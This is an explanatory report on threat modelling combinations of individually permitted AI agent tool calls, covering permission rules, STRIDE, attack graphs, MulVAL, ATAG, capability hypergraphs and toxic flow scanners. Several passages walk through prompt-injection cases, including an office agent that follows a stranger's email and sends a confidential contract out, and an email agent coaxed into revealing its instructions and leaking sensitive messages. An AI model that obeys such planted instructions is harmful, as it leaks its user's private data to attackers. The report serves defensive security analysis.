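# Graph-Based Threat Modelling for Combinations of Permitted Actions by AI Agents

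## Why checking one action at a time can miss harm

Software that controls AI agents often checks each action separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a sequence of permitted actions. Graph-based threat modelling, which grew out of an older practice in computer security, looks for these harmful combinations. An analyst lists the agent's tools, draws a line wherever one tool's output can become another's input, and searches the resulting network for routes that end in harm, such as a confidential file being emailed to a stranger.

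### The agent loop and its permission checks

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action through an interface the developer has provided, such as reading a file or sending an email. The program executes each call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before then. Nobody sets their order in advance, because the model picks each call after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The ordered record of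 calls and results in one task is the agent's trajectory.

An agent's tools come from several suppliers. Codex has some built in, such as a shell for running commands, and users can add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets the language model discover and invoke tools on its own. Users can also install skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when it needs them. The open standard that followed, Agent Skills, requires only one file with a name, a description and instructions, though a skill's author may add executable code. An agent may therefore have a set of tools that no single developer designed or examined as a whole.

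The program running an agent usually checks each tool call before executing it. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude models, lists six steps. First, the developer's own scripts, called hooks, can refuse the call. The program then checks deny rules, followed by ask rules, which send the call for confirmation. Next, it applies the session's permission mode, a general setting that may, for example, approve all file edits in the working folder. It then checks allow rules. Any call still unsettled goes to a callback, a function in the developer's application that makes the final decision. Each rule names a tool and can also specify a pattern in its inputs, so one rule might allow all file reading and another might block any deletion command. Docker's *Permissions* page describes a similar scheme of deny, allow and ask rules.

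A permitted action here means a tool call that passes the check on that call alone. The rules contain a few exceptions for combinations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changing directory and running a read-only command of git (a program that tracks versions of code) can each go ahead without a prompt. When one command line does both and the command changes the directory, Claude Code prompts the user, because git can execute scripts that it finds in the new directory. An engineer had to notice that pair and write a rule for it. A developer could also write a hook that records earlier calls, but the rules themselves don't record them.

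### A contract leaves the office

For example, an office agent working for a purchasing manager might have four tools. `read_inbox` returns her email, `read_contracts` opens files in the company's contract folder, `send_email` sends messages and attachments from her account, and `calendar` reads and books her appointments. The company has a rule allowing each tool. She is entitled to read her own mail and her department's contracts, she writes to people outside the company every day, and confirming every appointment by hand would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

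One morning she asks the agent to deal with the overnight mail. A stranger has written to propose a meeting about a supplier called Northgate, and in the same message tells her assistant to send the current Northgate contract beforehand.

| Step | Tool call | Why it passes the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox`, messages since yesterday | She may read her own mail | Twelve messages enter the prompt, the stranger's among them |
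| 2 | `calendar`, Thursday | She may see her own appointments | The agent finds a free hour |
| 3 | `read_contracts`, Northgate | She has access to the folder | The contract enters the prompt |
| 4 | `send_email`, to the stranger, contract attached | She may write to outside addresses | The contract leaves the company |

The agent then reports that it has answered the mail and proposed a meeting for Thursday. The harm came from a composition, meaning two or more permitted actions whose joint effect differs from the effect of each alone. Nobody stole a password, and no tool malfunctioned.

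Stricter rules for individual calls could not stop this leak without also blocking legitimate work. Suppose the stranger turns out to be Northgate's real lawyer, and a week later the manager herself tells the agent to send him the same contract. The agent makes a call identical to the one at step 4, but this time the manager wants it to go through. A check whose only input is the call must return the same verdict both times, so it either allows the leak or blocks her work. The two cases differ in where the request came from, which the call does not record.

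### Whose instruction, whose authority

The stranger's extra line is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in content that the agent reads and follows. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces both problems to the mixing of trusted and untrusted material. In the loop Bolin describes, this mixing happens when the program appends each tool result to the prompt that holds the user's request. OpenAI's interface labels the parts of the prompt and ranks developers' instructions above users' messages. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and Willison thinks it cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from.

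He distinguishes prompt injection, where the person typing is the victim, as in the office example, from jailbreaking, where that person is the attacker and wants the model to produce something embarrassing or forbidden. He doesn't claim that an injection works every time, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. The agent could follow the trajectory in the table, with a probability that depends on the model and on the stranger's wording.

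Computer security calls a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

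Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with all of them. Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would block writes that customers have good reasons to want. Blocking writes to the system directory would also fail, because some customers have legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters", holds authority from each, and cannot specify which authority it is using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody leads into misusing it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a reference the customer supplied, and the customer had none for the billing file.

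Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's article, applies the idea to AI agents. The office agent roughly fits, because its authority over the contracts comes from the manager and its instruction comes from the stranger. But Hardy's compiler ran fixed code and the customer could influence only a file name, whereas the stranger gives the agent a whole task and the model works out the steps.

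Willison's lethal trifecta is a rule of thumb for recognising agents in this position. Its three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The office agent has them in `read_contracts`, `read_inbox` and `send_email`. The last two tools would be enough, since an inbox also contains private data; Willison's own example is a message asking the assistant to forward password-reset emails. He also points to a GitHub connector that combined all three elements by itself. If the office agent's `calendar` tool can invite outsiders, it can also send text out in invitations and receive instructions in invitations from strangers.

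Willison thinks the only safe course for users who assemble their own tools is to avoid the combination. He distrusts filtering products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. His rule is deliberately coarse. It addresses data theft, but a stranger can trick an agent into deleting files even if the agent has no outward channel. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* notes that security analysts often choose different trios, some of which include the ability to change other company systems. Willison's rule also excludes many useful assistants, including the office agent, without showing which routes through their tools are dangerous.

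A person who confirmed every outgoing message might well catch the contract at step 4, and the MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The amount of protection depends on how many calls the person has to read. Many of Claude Code's prompts offer to stop asking about a given command. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Willison reports on his weblog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made this mode the default on three of its subscription plans.

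### Reviewing the design, component by component

Security engineers try to find such weaknesses before a system goes into use. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, defines threat modelling as a methodical review of a system's design to discover and correct security problems. The reviewers list the assets worth protecting, the entry points open to an attacker, and the paths between them. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, recommends a data-flow diagram as the minimum. The diagram shows processes, data stores, outside parties, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between areas that deserve different levels of trust. For the office agent, the outside parties are the manager and her correspondents, the stores are the mailbox, the contract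 folder and the calendar, and the processes are the agent and its four tools. A trust boundary separates the company from everyone who writes to it.

The reviewers then go through the diagram with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. *The Threats To Our Products*, a Microsoft memo to the company's product teams, recommended using it in the design phase. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a later method called "STRIDE per element", in which the reviewer takes one element of the diagram at a time and considers which threats apply to it. All six can apply to processes. The usual concerns are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows and stores, and spoofing and repudiation for outside parties. A review of the four office tools might run as follows.

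| Threat | Meaning | Finding for the four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making false claims of identity | Each tool runs only under the manager's login |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | The two reading tools cannot write; the other two change only her own mail and appointments |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | The system logs every call |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | `read_contracts` opens only files she may open; `send_email` uses an encrypted connection |
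| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Each tool has a rate limit |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | No tool has more rights than she has |

All four tools pass when checked individually. The leak belongs in the fourth row, but neither tool in that row causes it alone. `read_contracts` gives the contract to an agent that is allowed to have it, and `send_email` delivers what the manager's account sends.

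Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, reports the same pattern from his professional reviews of agent systems. In his constructed example, a company assistant's email intake, document retrieval, planning model and tool connectors each satisfy STRIDE, yet an attack like EchoLeak (a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot) passes through them all. He does not say how many real reviews failed in this way. Twenty years earlier, Hernan and colleagues had conceded that they could not show that components which resist a threat individually still resist it once joined, and they wrote that threats frequently appear only at that stage. They also advised reviewers not to get too caught up in tracing follow-up consequences. That advice is reasonable for people working by hand, but in the office example the attack consists entirely of a follow-up consequence.

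The STRIDE diagram already contains the leak. One arrow runs from the correspondents through the mailbox to the agent, another from the contract folder to the agent, and a third from the agent back to the correspondents. A reviewer who follows the arrows will see the problem, and Schneider agrees that STRIDE exposes it when the reviewer applies it to the attack path instead of the parts. Microsoft itself warns that the checklist is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Checking the paths is manageable with four tools, since there are only 24 ways to call three different ones in order, but it is much harder with forty tools, where there are 59,280.

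Longer checklists do not remove that difficulty. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to MCP implementations, and *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. With the extra category, a reviewer would probably write "prompt injection" beside `read_inbox`, but someone would still have to trace the path from there to the contract folder and out through `send_email`. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, comes closer to tracing such paths with a causal threat graph. Its arrows lead from attacker-controlled content to the eventual damage and are labelled with the technique and conditions for each step.

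Researchers have responded to this problem in three ways. One is to search a graph for dangerous combinations of tools and remove or guard them before the agent starts work. Another is to limit the agent to previously audited plans or sets of tools. The third is to let the agent choose its calls freely, but to judge each one as it happens, based on earlier calls and data.

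## How a graph represents combinations of permitted actions

All three approaches need a notation for what an agent's tools can do together. Researchers have taken most of theirs from network security, where administrators had a similar problem with computers that looked safe individually but were unsafe in combination.

### Attack graphs for computer networks

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of every path through a system that ends with an intruder reaching their goal. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a report for the US Air Force.

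The graph has four parts: states, transitions between them, the states in which an attack can start, and the states in which the intruder has succeeded. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, including which machines trust each other and what privileges the intruder has on each. A transition is one step by the intruder, with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. An attack is any path from a starting state to a success state.

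A program called a model checker builds the graph. It finds every state the model can reach from the start, keeps those that can lead to an unsafe state, and discards the rest. Sheyner and colleagues prove that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and only states that are part of an attack. This guarantee applies only to the model, so if the analyst forgot a kind of step, the graph will lack every attack that uses it.

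The paper's example network has two machines behind a firewall, and the intruder wants administrator rights on the one that runs a database. One possible chain of steps starts with a flaw in the file-transfer service, which lets him plant a file that makes the target trust his computer. He then logs in remotely without a password and exploits a faulty local program to become administrator. Remote login is usually a legitimate action by an ordinary user, but the paper includes it as an attack step. Attack graphs could therefore represent permitted actions long before anyone applied them to AI agents.

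The drawback is size. If a state consists of independent yes-or-no facts, twenty facts give 2²⁰ possible states, which is more than a million.

### Rules with several conditions

MulVAL, a network analyser (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), stores each fact about the network separately instead of listing whole states. It derives new facts from these using rules written in Datalog, a logic language used for databases. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions, all of which must hold. For example, under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if five conditions are met: a program on the machine has a known flaw, the flaw gives remote attackers extra privileges, the program runs as a network service, the attacker can reach that service, and the attacker is malicious.

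A derived fact can serve as a condition in another rule. For example, an attacker who can run code on one machine can send traffic to every machine it is allowed to contact, and the first rule may then apply to one of those machines. MulVAL repeats this until it derives no new facts. The 2005 version had 24 rules and, once it had the data, could analyse networks of thousands of machines in seconds.

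Some of the attacks it finds exploit normal software behaviour. Ou and colleagues learned from system administrators that a common file-sharing system had contributed to many intrusions. Depending on the configuration, an attacker who controls one client machine may be able to open any file on the server, even if the server software has no flaw.

Drawn as a picture, the derivation is called a logical attack graph. It has nodes for facts, for applications of rules, and for conclusions. A rule node needs all its incoming facts, whereas a conclusion needs only one rule that supports it. An analyst could write the office leak in the same notation:

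```
leak(Document, Stranger) :-
    canRead(agent, Document),
    private(Document),
    getsTextFrom(agent, Stranger),
    canSendTo(agent, Stranger).
```

The capitalised names are variables, so this one rule covers every contract in the folder and every outside correspondent.

### ATAG's extension to AI agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extend MulVAL to applications made up of several AI agents. They add facts about which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the output, what tools each agent has, which agents exchange messages directly or through shared storage, and which have contact with the internet. Other facts cover the language model behind each agent, the known attacks that work on that model, and any safeguard the agent lacks, such as an input filter. They compiled the known attacks into a database of 44 records on 37 model versions, using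 three papers and their own experiments.

ATAG was tested on two applications running on GPT-4o-mini. The first is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The first agent extracts the city and dates from the request, the second researches the city, and the third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a line to the request telling the planner to prefer a certain blog, where hidden text recommends a bar at a location the attacker has chosen. The itinerary then sends the traveller there. ATAG's graph has one conclusion for each agent. The first agent is open to prompt injection, so the second can be led to act beyond its job, and the third can then give the user false information.

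The other application, an automatic email responder, is closer to the office agent. A coordinating agent directs others that fetch messages, sort them by category and urgency, and draft and send replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the agent with termination and asks for its standing instructions, which it includes in its reply. He then poses as someone with an urgent work request and asks for a list of recent messages marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential". The drafting agent searches the mailbox and, using its ordinary permission to reply, sends him each message's sender, subject and opening words. The graph links this leak back through the sorting and fetching agents to the original injection.

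Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. They had written the rules to fit those attacks, however, so the case studies show that the notation can describe such attacks but do not show that it can find unfamiliar ones. The rule for data theft in their code also looks too specific, because it requires that an attacker can first make the drafting agent reveal its instructions. An attacker who guessed how the responder worked could skip that step and make the urgent request directly, but ATAG would not derive the theft if the agent kept its instructions secret.

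Most of ATAG's rules also require a known weakness in the language model, so ATAG would produce no attack paths for an agent that has a dangerous set of tools but runs on a model missing from the database.

### Flow graphs

In a flow graph, the nodes are tools, or their inputs and outputs, and the edges show what can pass from one to another. The graph does not include the attacker's techniques. The analyst marks the sources, where sensitive or untrusted data enters the agent's work, and the sinks, where that data would do harm if it arrived. A search then follows the edges from each source and reports any sink it reaches.

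In the office example, `read_inbox` is a source of untrusted text, `read_contracts` is a source of sensitive data, and `send_email` is the sink. An engineer could find the edges in a conventional program by reading its code, but an agent's code doesn't determine them, because every tool result joins the prompt and the model may copy any part of it into any later call. A cautious analyst therefore draws an edge from every tool that returns text to every other tool that accepts it. For forty tools that both return and accept text, that makes 1,560 edges.

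The leak requires the graph's edge from `read_contracts` to `send_email`. The manager uses the same edge when she asks the agent to send a contract to Northgate's lawyer, so a search that reports every path from sensitive data to outgoing mail will also report her ordinary work. In the leak, two paths meet at `send_email`, one carrying the contract as the attachment and the other carrying the stranger's text as the reason for sending it. An ordinary edge connects only two nodes, so it cannot by itself represent that the leak requires both inputs.

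### Hypergraphs and closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, handles this with a directed hypergraph, in which a single edge can start from several nodes. The nodes are capabilities, meaning things the system can do or obtain. Each hyperedge is a pair (S, T), where a system that has every capability in S gains those in T. In Spera's running example, a travel assistant can work out the best price only when it has the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

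The office agent needs four hyperedges.

| Hyperedge | Capabilities required | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | `read_inbox` | outside text |
| e2 | `read_contracts` | private data |
| e3 | `calendar` | free times |
| e4 | outside text, private data, `send_email` | leak |

For simplicity, these edges treat the inbox only as a source of outside text and assume that the calendar has no contact with outsiders.

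The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and, for every hyperedge (S, T), contains T whenever it contains all of S. The analyst chooses a set of forbidden capabilities, here just the leak, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them. Spera proves that a sequence of steps from A to a goal exists exactly when the goal is in the closure. Computing the closure can therefore replace a search through all possible orders of steps.

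The calculation uses a worklist, a list of capabilities the program has reached but not yet processed. Each hyperedge has a counter that starts at the number of capabilities it requires. The program takes a capability off the list and subtracts one from the counter of every hyperedge that requires it. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds to the list any capability that hyperedge gives, unless that capability has been on the list before. The calculation ends when the list is empty.

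| Capability processed | Counter that changes | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | e1 from 1 to 0 | outside text |
| `read_contracts` | e2 from 1 to 0 | private data |
| `send_email` | e4 from 3 to 2 | none |
| `calendar` | e3 from 1 to 0 | free times |
| outside text | e4 from 2 to 1 | none |
| private data | e4 from 1 to 0 | leak |
| free times | none | none |
| leak | none | none |

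The leak is in the closure, so the set of four tools is unsafe. With n capabilities, m hyperedges and at most k requirements per hyperedge, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n + mk, written O(n + mk), because each capability enters the list at most once and the program reduces each counter at most k times. In the office example, n is 8, m is 4 and k is 3, and the program reduces counters six times in total.

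### Minimal unsafe sets

Once an audit has found that a set of tools is unsafe, the next step is to identify which tools are responsible. A minimal unsafe set has a closure that contains something forbidden, but removing any one tool makes the set safe. The office agent has one such set.

| Tool removed | What is missing | Leak still in the closure? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | outside text | No |
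| `read_contracts` | private data | No |
| `send_email` | a way to send | No |
| `calendar` | free times | Yes |

The minimal unsafe set is therefore `read_inbox`, `read_contracts` and `send_email`. Adding tools never shrinks a closure, so any collection that includes these three is unsafe. Every unsafe collection contains a minimal unsafe set, which an analyst can find by trying to remove each tool in turn and keeping only those whose removal would make the remaining collection safe. With a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, an analyst can check a new collection by seeing whether it contains any of them.

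The minimal unsafe set depends on which hyperedges the analyst includes. If the analyst adds an edge from `read_inbox` to private data to account for the manager's private mail, the set shrinks to `read_inbox` and `send_email`, and removing `read_contracts` no longer helps.

Checking whether a single set of tools is a minimal unsafe set is easy. For a set of three tools, the program computes one closure for the whole set and one for each of the three pairs within it. Spera's claim that this check is coNP-complete is almost certainly wrong. His own definition provides a fast method, and a coNP-complete problem can have one only if P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take much longer, however, because there can be so many. If a leak has three requirements and a different group of ten tools can meet each one, the thirty tools produce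 1,000 minimal unsafe sets.

To make the agent safe, the analyst must remove at least one tool from every minimal unsafe set, preferably removing as few tools as possible. Finding the fewest tools to remove is called the minimum hitting set problem, and it is hard in general. According to Jha's summary of *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, finding the smallest set of security measures that blocks every attack on a network is equivalent to this problem. The paper offers a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and has a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

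The hypergraph can also be used to find risks from tools that the agent does not have yet. Suppose the office agent has every tool except `send_email`. Its closure contains outside text and private data, and hyperedge e4 lacks only one requirement. An auditor could flag `send_email` as the tool that would make the agent unsafe if installed.

### Two safe sets can make an unsafe one

The central result in Spera's paper is that joining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe set. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one hyperedge from {u₁, u₂} to f. The hyperedge requires both u₁ and u₂, so {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure. Neither contains f, so both are safe. The closure of their union does contain f, so the union is unsafe.

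Suppose one agent has the office tools `read_inbox` and `send_email`, and a colleague's agent has only `read_contracts`. Under the four hyperedges above, neither agent can leak a contract alone. If they start sharing their results, they have all three tools between them and can leak one. An auditor could therefore be right to approve each agent separately and still miss the leak.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine separate privileges, and presents his contribution as an exact formulation for AI agents. The small example also disproves two of his other results. He claims that capability gains show diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability adds no more to a large set than to a small one. But adding u₂ to an empty set yields one capability, whereas adding it to {u₁} yields two, u₂ and f. His guarantee for a greedy method of choosing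 new capabilities depends on this claim, so it fails too. He also claims that any safe addition must supply the last missing requirement of some hyperedge, but u₁ is a safe addition to the empty set and leaves u₂ missing. These errors do not affect the definition of closure, the algorithm or the proof about joining safe sets.

The further claim that ordinary graphs cannot show this effect is true when every edge means that one capability is enough to obtain another. In such a graph, any path to f starts from a single capability, which belongs to one of the two sets, so f was already reachable from that set alone. But an analyst can add a node that becomes active only when both u₁ and u₂ are present. Spera concedes this in a remark, but excludes such nodes because they don't represent genuine capabilities of the system. MulVAL's graphs already contain them as rule nodes, which need all their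 conditions to be met. Sheyner's graphs can show the effect with ordinary edges because each node is an entire state, which can include both capabilities. The limitation therefore comes from what Spera allows as a node, and does not apply to tools built on MulVAL.

In a companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) translates each hyperedge into a Datalog rule and each rule back into a hyperedge. The closure equals the set of facts that the rules can derive, and a minimal unsafe set equals a smallest set of starting facts from which the forbidden conclusion follows. The equivalence covers only rules without variables. MulVAL's rules have variables, but for a given network one can replace each rule with copies that name particular machines and users. Database researchers already have methods for updating derived facts when a rule changes, and the translation would make these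 methods useful whenever a user installs another skill.

### How often tools depend on each other jointly

Joint requirements seem common enough that plain flow graphs will often be inadequate. Spera estimates that 42.6% of 900 tool trajectories from two public tool-use benchmarks contain at least one joint requirement (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%).

| Benchmark | Share with a joint requirement | How Spera identified it |
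|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 47.4% | An automatic rule, checked by two people on a 10% sample |
| TaskBench DAG | 36.5% | Labels supplied with the benchmark |

The estimate is weak evidence. Spera is the paper's only author, works for Minerva CQ, and discloses a provisional patent on the method. He writes at one point that he validated the claim on four benchmarks, but elsewhere that the work on two of them, AgentBench and Gorilla, is still to be done, and he lists their results as "pending". In the companion paper, he attributes the same percentage and the same 900 sessions to a telecoms application with 12 capabilities, and doesn't explain how this fits with the benchmarks.

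Even if the figure is right, it measures how often ordinary tasks need several inputs at once, including harmless tasks such as booking a trip from a flight and a hotel. It supports using a notation that can express joint requirements, but it does not show how many agents have a dangerous combination of tools.

### What closure leaves out

Closure assumes that the system never loses a capability it has gained. Spera states this when he compares his hypergraphs with Petri nets, an older notation in which a step can use up its inputs. In the companion paper, he lists revocable capabilities among the cases the theory does not cover.

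The assumption is reasonable for the office leak, since reading a contract doesn't make the agent forget the stranger's email. It fails for actions that destroy something. Suppose a company has one file and one backup of it, and its agent has three tools: `delete_original`, `delete_backup` and `make_backup`, which copies the original.

| Order of calls | What remains |
|---|---|
| `delete_backup`, `make_backup`, `delete_original` | The new backup |
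| `delete_original`, `delete_backup`, `make_backup` | Nothing, because there is no original left to copy |

Both rows contain the same three calls, each of which the company permits, but only one order loses the file. Closure gives the same result for both orders because "original exists" and "backup exists", if they are in the starting set, stay there whatever the agent deletes. The analyst could add a hyperedge from the two deletion tools to "file lost", but then every agent with both tools would count as unsafe, including one whose software enforces the harmless order.

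Some safeguards raise the same problem. A company could have its software withdraw `send_email` for the rest of a task as soon as the agent opens a contract, so that the agent could no longer email the contract to the stranger. The closure would still contain the leak, because computing it only adds to the set. An audit based on closure alone would therefore report the leak whether or not the company had taken this precaution.

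Closure also doesn't capture how many times an agent performs an action. It shows only whether the agent can issue a refund, so ten refunds of £90 look the same as one, even if the company requires a manager's approval for anything over £100.

The state graphs of Sheyner and colleagues can represent lost capabilities, because a transition can make a fact false. The file and its backup need four states: both exist, only the original exists, only the backup exists, or neither exists. An analyst can mark the last state as unsafe and use the model checker to find the sequences of calls that lead to it. Thirty files, each with a backup, would have 4³⁰ possible states, about a billion billion, but a model checker can sometimes handle that many by storing them in compressed form.

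## The case for searching the graph before deployment

When an operator installs an agent, nobody knows which tasks it will get or in what order it will call its tools, but the operator can find out which tools it has, what data each one returns and what each one can change. Supporters of searching the graph before deployment argue that this information is enough to find most dangerous combinations of actions, and that the best time to remove them is before the agent reads any untrusted input, such as an email from a stranger.

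If the office agent has no tool that can send anything outside the company, no message from a stranger can trick it into emailing out a contract. A developer who relies on the model to resist prompt injections has only a probability that it will. If a set of tools is safe, every subset of it is also safe, whatever the order of the calls. One audit can therefore cover more trajectories than anyone could test, provided that the graph includes every relevant edge and that closure can represent the harm.

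Mistakes are also easier to correct before deployment. Once `send_email` has delivered the contract, the company can't get it back, so a check made just before sending has to be right immediately. An analyst who finds the same route a week before launch has time to question the tool's supplier and change the design. If the tools are public, the analyst can also warn other people who use them together.

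### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argued for searching the graph before deployment when it introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025. An agent may use any combination of its tools, so Invariant Labs thinks a security review has to consider every subset of them. Forty tools have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about a trillion. Nobody can review those one by one, but a program can search a graph for the few patterns that matter.

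In Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the program first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its data can be trusted, how sensitive that data is and whether the tool could send data out. It then picks out the sequences that would break security if the agent ran them, and scores each one. Neither announcement explains how the program calculates the score or how often its warnings are right.

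Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* gives more detail about what the company's scanner looks for. It defines two toxic flows.

| Toxic flow | Tools required | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | One that returns untrusted content, one that exposes private data, and one that can send information to the attacker or make it public | The attacker obtains private data |
| Destructive | One that returns untrusted content, and one with an irreversible effect, such as deleting a file or sending money | Permanent damage |

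The data-leak flow restates Willison's lethal trifecta as a list of tools. The destructive flow covers damage that the trifecta omits. One tool can fill several roles, so the office agent's `read_inbox` and `send_email` match the data-leak definition even without `read_contracts`.

These definitions require that the tools be present together, but not that data can pass from one to the next. This is a reasonable shortcut for an agent that puts every tool result into its prompt. It will produce false alarms if, for example, one of the tools writes its results to a file that the agent never reads.

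The scanner started as part of MCP-scan, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan. The program searches a computer for the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and lists the MCP servers and skills it finds. It then connects to each server and retrieves its tool descriptions. Some checks run locally. For the others, the program sends Snyk the skills and the tools' names and descriptions. Starting a local server runs whatever command is in its configuration file, so Snyk recommends scanning untrusted components in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage. Companies can run the scan automatically whenever their developers change a project, or at regular intervals in the background.

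Agent Scan's list of threats includes toxic flows, injections hidden in tool descriptions, and malware in skills. According to Snyk's *Product Updates*, the version built into the company's main command-line program now reports "risk indicators" instead of issue codes. A copy of Snyk's instructions on TypingMind describes the same change in the separate program from version 0.6 and adds that Snyk plans to retire the older output.

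The scan is limited by the descriptions it collects. If the supplier of `calendar` doesn't mention that the tool emails invitations to outsiders, the scanner may not recognise it as a way for data to leave. Invariant Labs said that toxic flow analysis could also use data recorded from running agents, which would help with such omissions. However, Agent Scan does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls.

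Snyk sells security tools, so Invariant Labs' claim that existing products leave these attacks "largely unmitigated" is also a sales pitch. Snyk's range goes beyond checks made in advance. Its *Agentic Development Security* advertises a product that enforces a company's list of approved MCP servers while agents are running.

The method has outside support from the consultancy Thoughtworks, which regularly rates new techniques. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) rated the method "Assess" in November 2025, meaning that it is worth exploring, and described it as still in its early stages. In April 2026 Thoughtworks kept the rating but called the method a primary technique for examining agents and urged teams to use tools such as Agent Scan. Its new example was a malicious skill with hidden instructions to steal data. Scanning that skill alone might catch it, so the example is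 weak evidence for searching combinations. Neither entry reports a test of the method.

### Recovering the graph from source code

A developer who has the agent's source code doesn't need to rely on descriptions. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds the graph from the code. The program works on agents written in Python with one of five frameworks (libraries of ready-made parts for building agents), but not on finished products such as Claude Code.

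AgentFlow's example has two agents. A research agent has a `web_search` tool and can hand work to an operations agent, which has `send_email`. The developer has set `send_email` to require approval every time. In the code, the link between the operations agent and its email tool is an entry in a list. An ordinary code analyser records the list but not the fact that the framework lets the model call anything in it. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs. It also traces each name to its definition, so it can link the entry `send_email` to the tool and its approval setting.

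AgentFlow uses these facts to build three graphs with the same nodes: agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies such as the approval setting.

| Graph | Meaning of an edge | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component dependency | One part belongs to another or is attached to it | The operations agent has `send_email`, and the approval setting is attached to that tool |
| Control flow | Execution may pass from an agent to a tool or to another agent | The research agent may hand over to the operations agent, which may call `send_email` after approval |
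| Data flow | Information may pass through prompts, tool inputs and results, messages or shared memory | A search result may reach the research agent, then the operations agent, then the text of an email |

AgentFlow can't determine from the code whether the research agent will ever hand over its work, so it includes every transfer that the program allows. This approach, called over-approximation, aims to cover every possible behaviour but also includes some impossible ones.

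Wang and colleagues then search the graphs for places where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. The query returns every combination of a prompt p, an agent a and a tool c that meets three conditions:

1. Data can flow from p to a, directly or through other agents.
2. Control can pass from a to c, and c is on a list of sensitive tools.
3. The agent can put data into the inputs of c.

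In the example, text from the research agent's prompt can travel to the operations agent with the handover and end up in an email, so all three conditions hold. The approval setting doesn't change this, because control still passes from the operations agent to the tool through the approval step, and Wang and colleagues' query doesn't exclude such paths. But the graph records the setting, so a developer could filter those paths out.

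The query also does not cover private data. For the office agent, it would check whether the prompt can influence a call to `send_email`, but not whether the agent can obtain a contract to attach. It is closer to Invariant Labs' destructive flow than to its data-leak flow.

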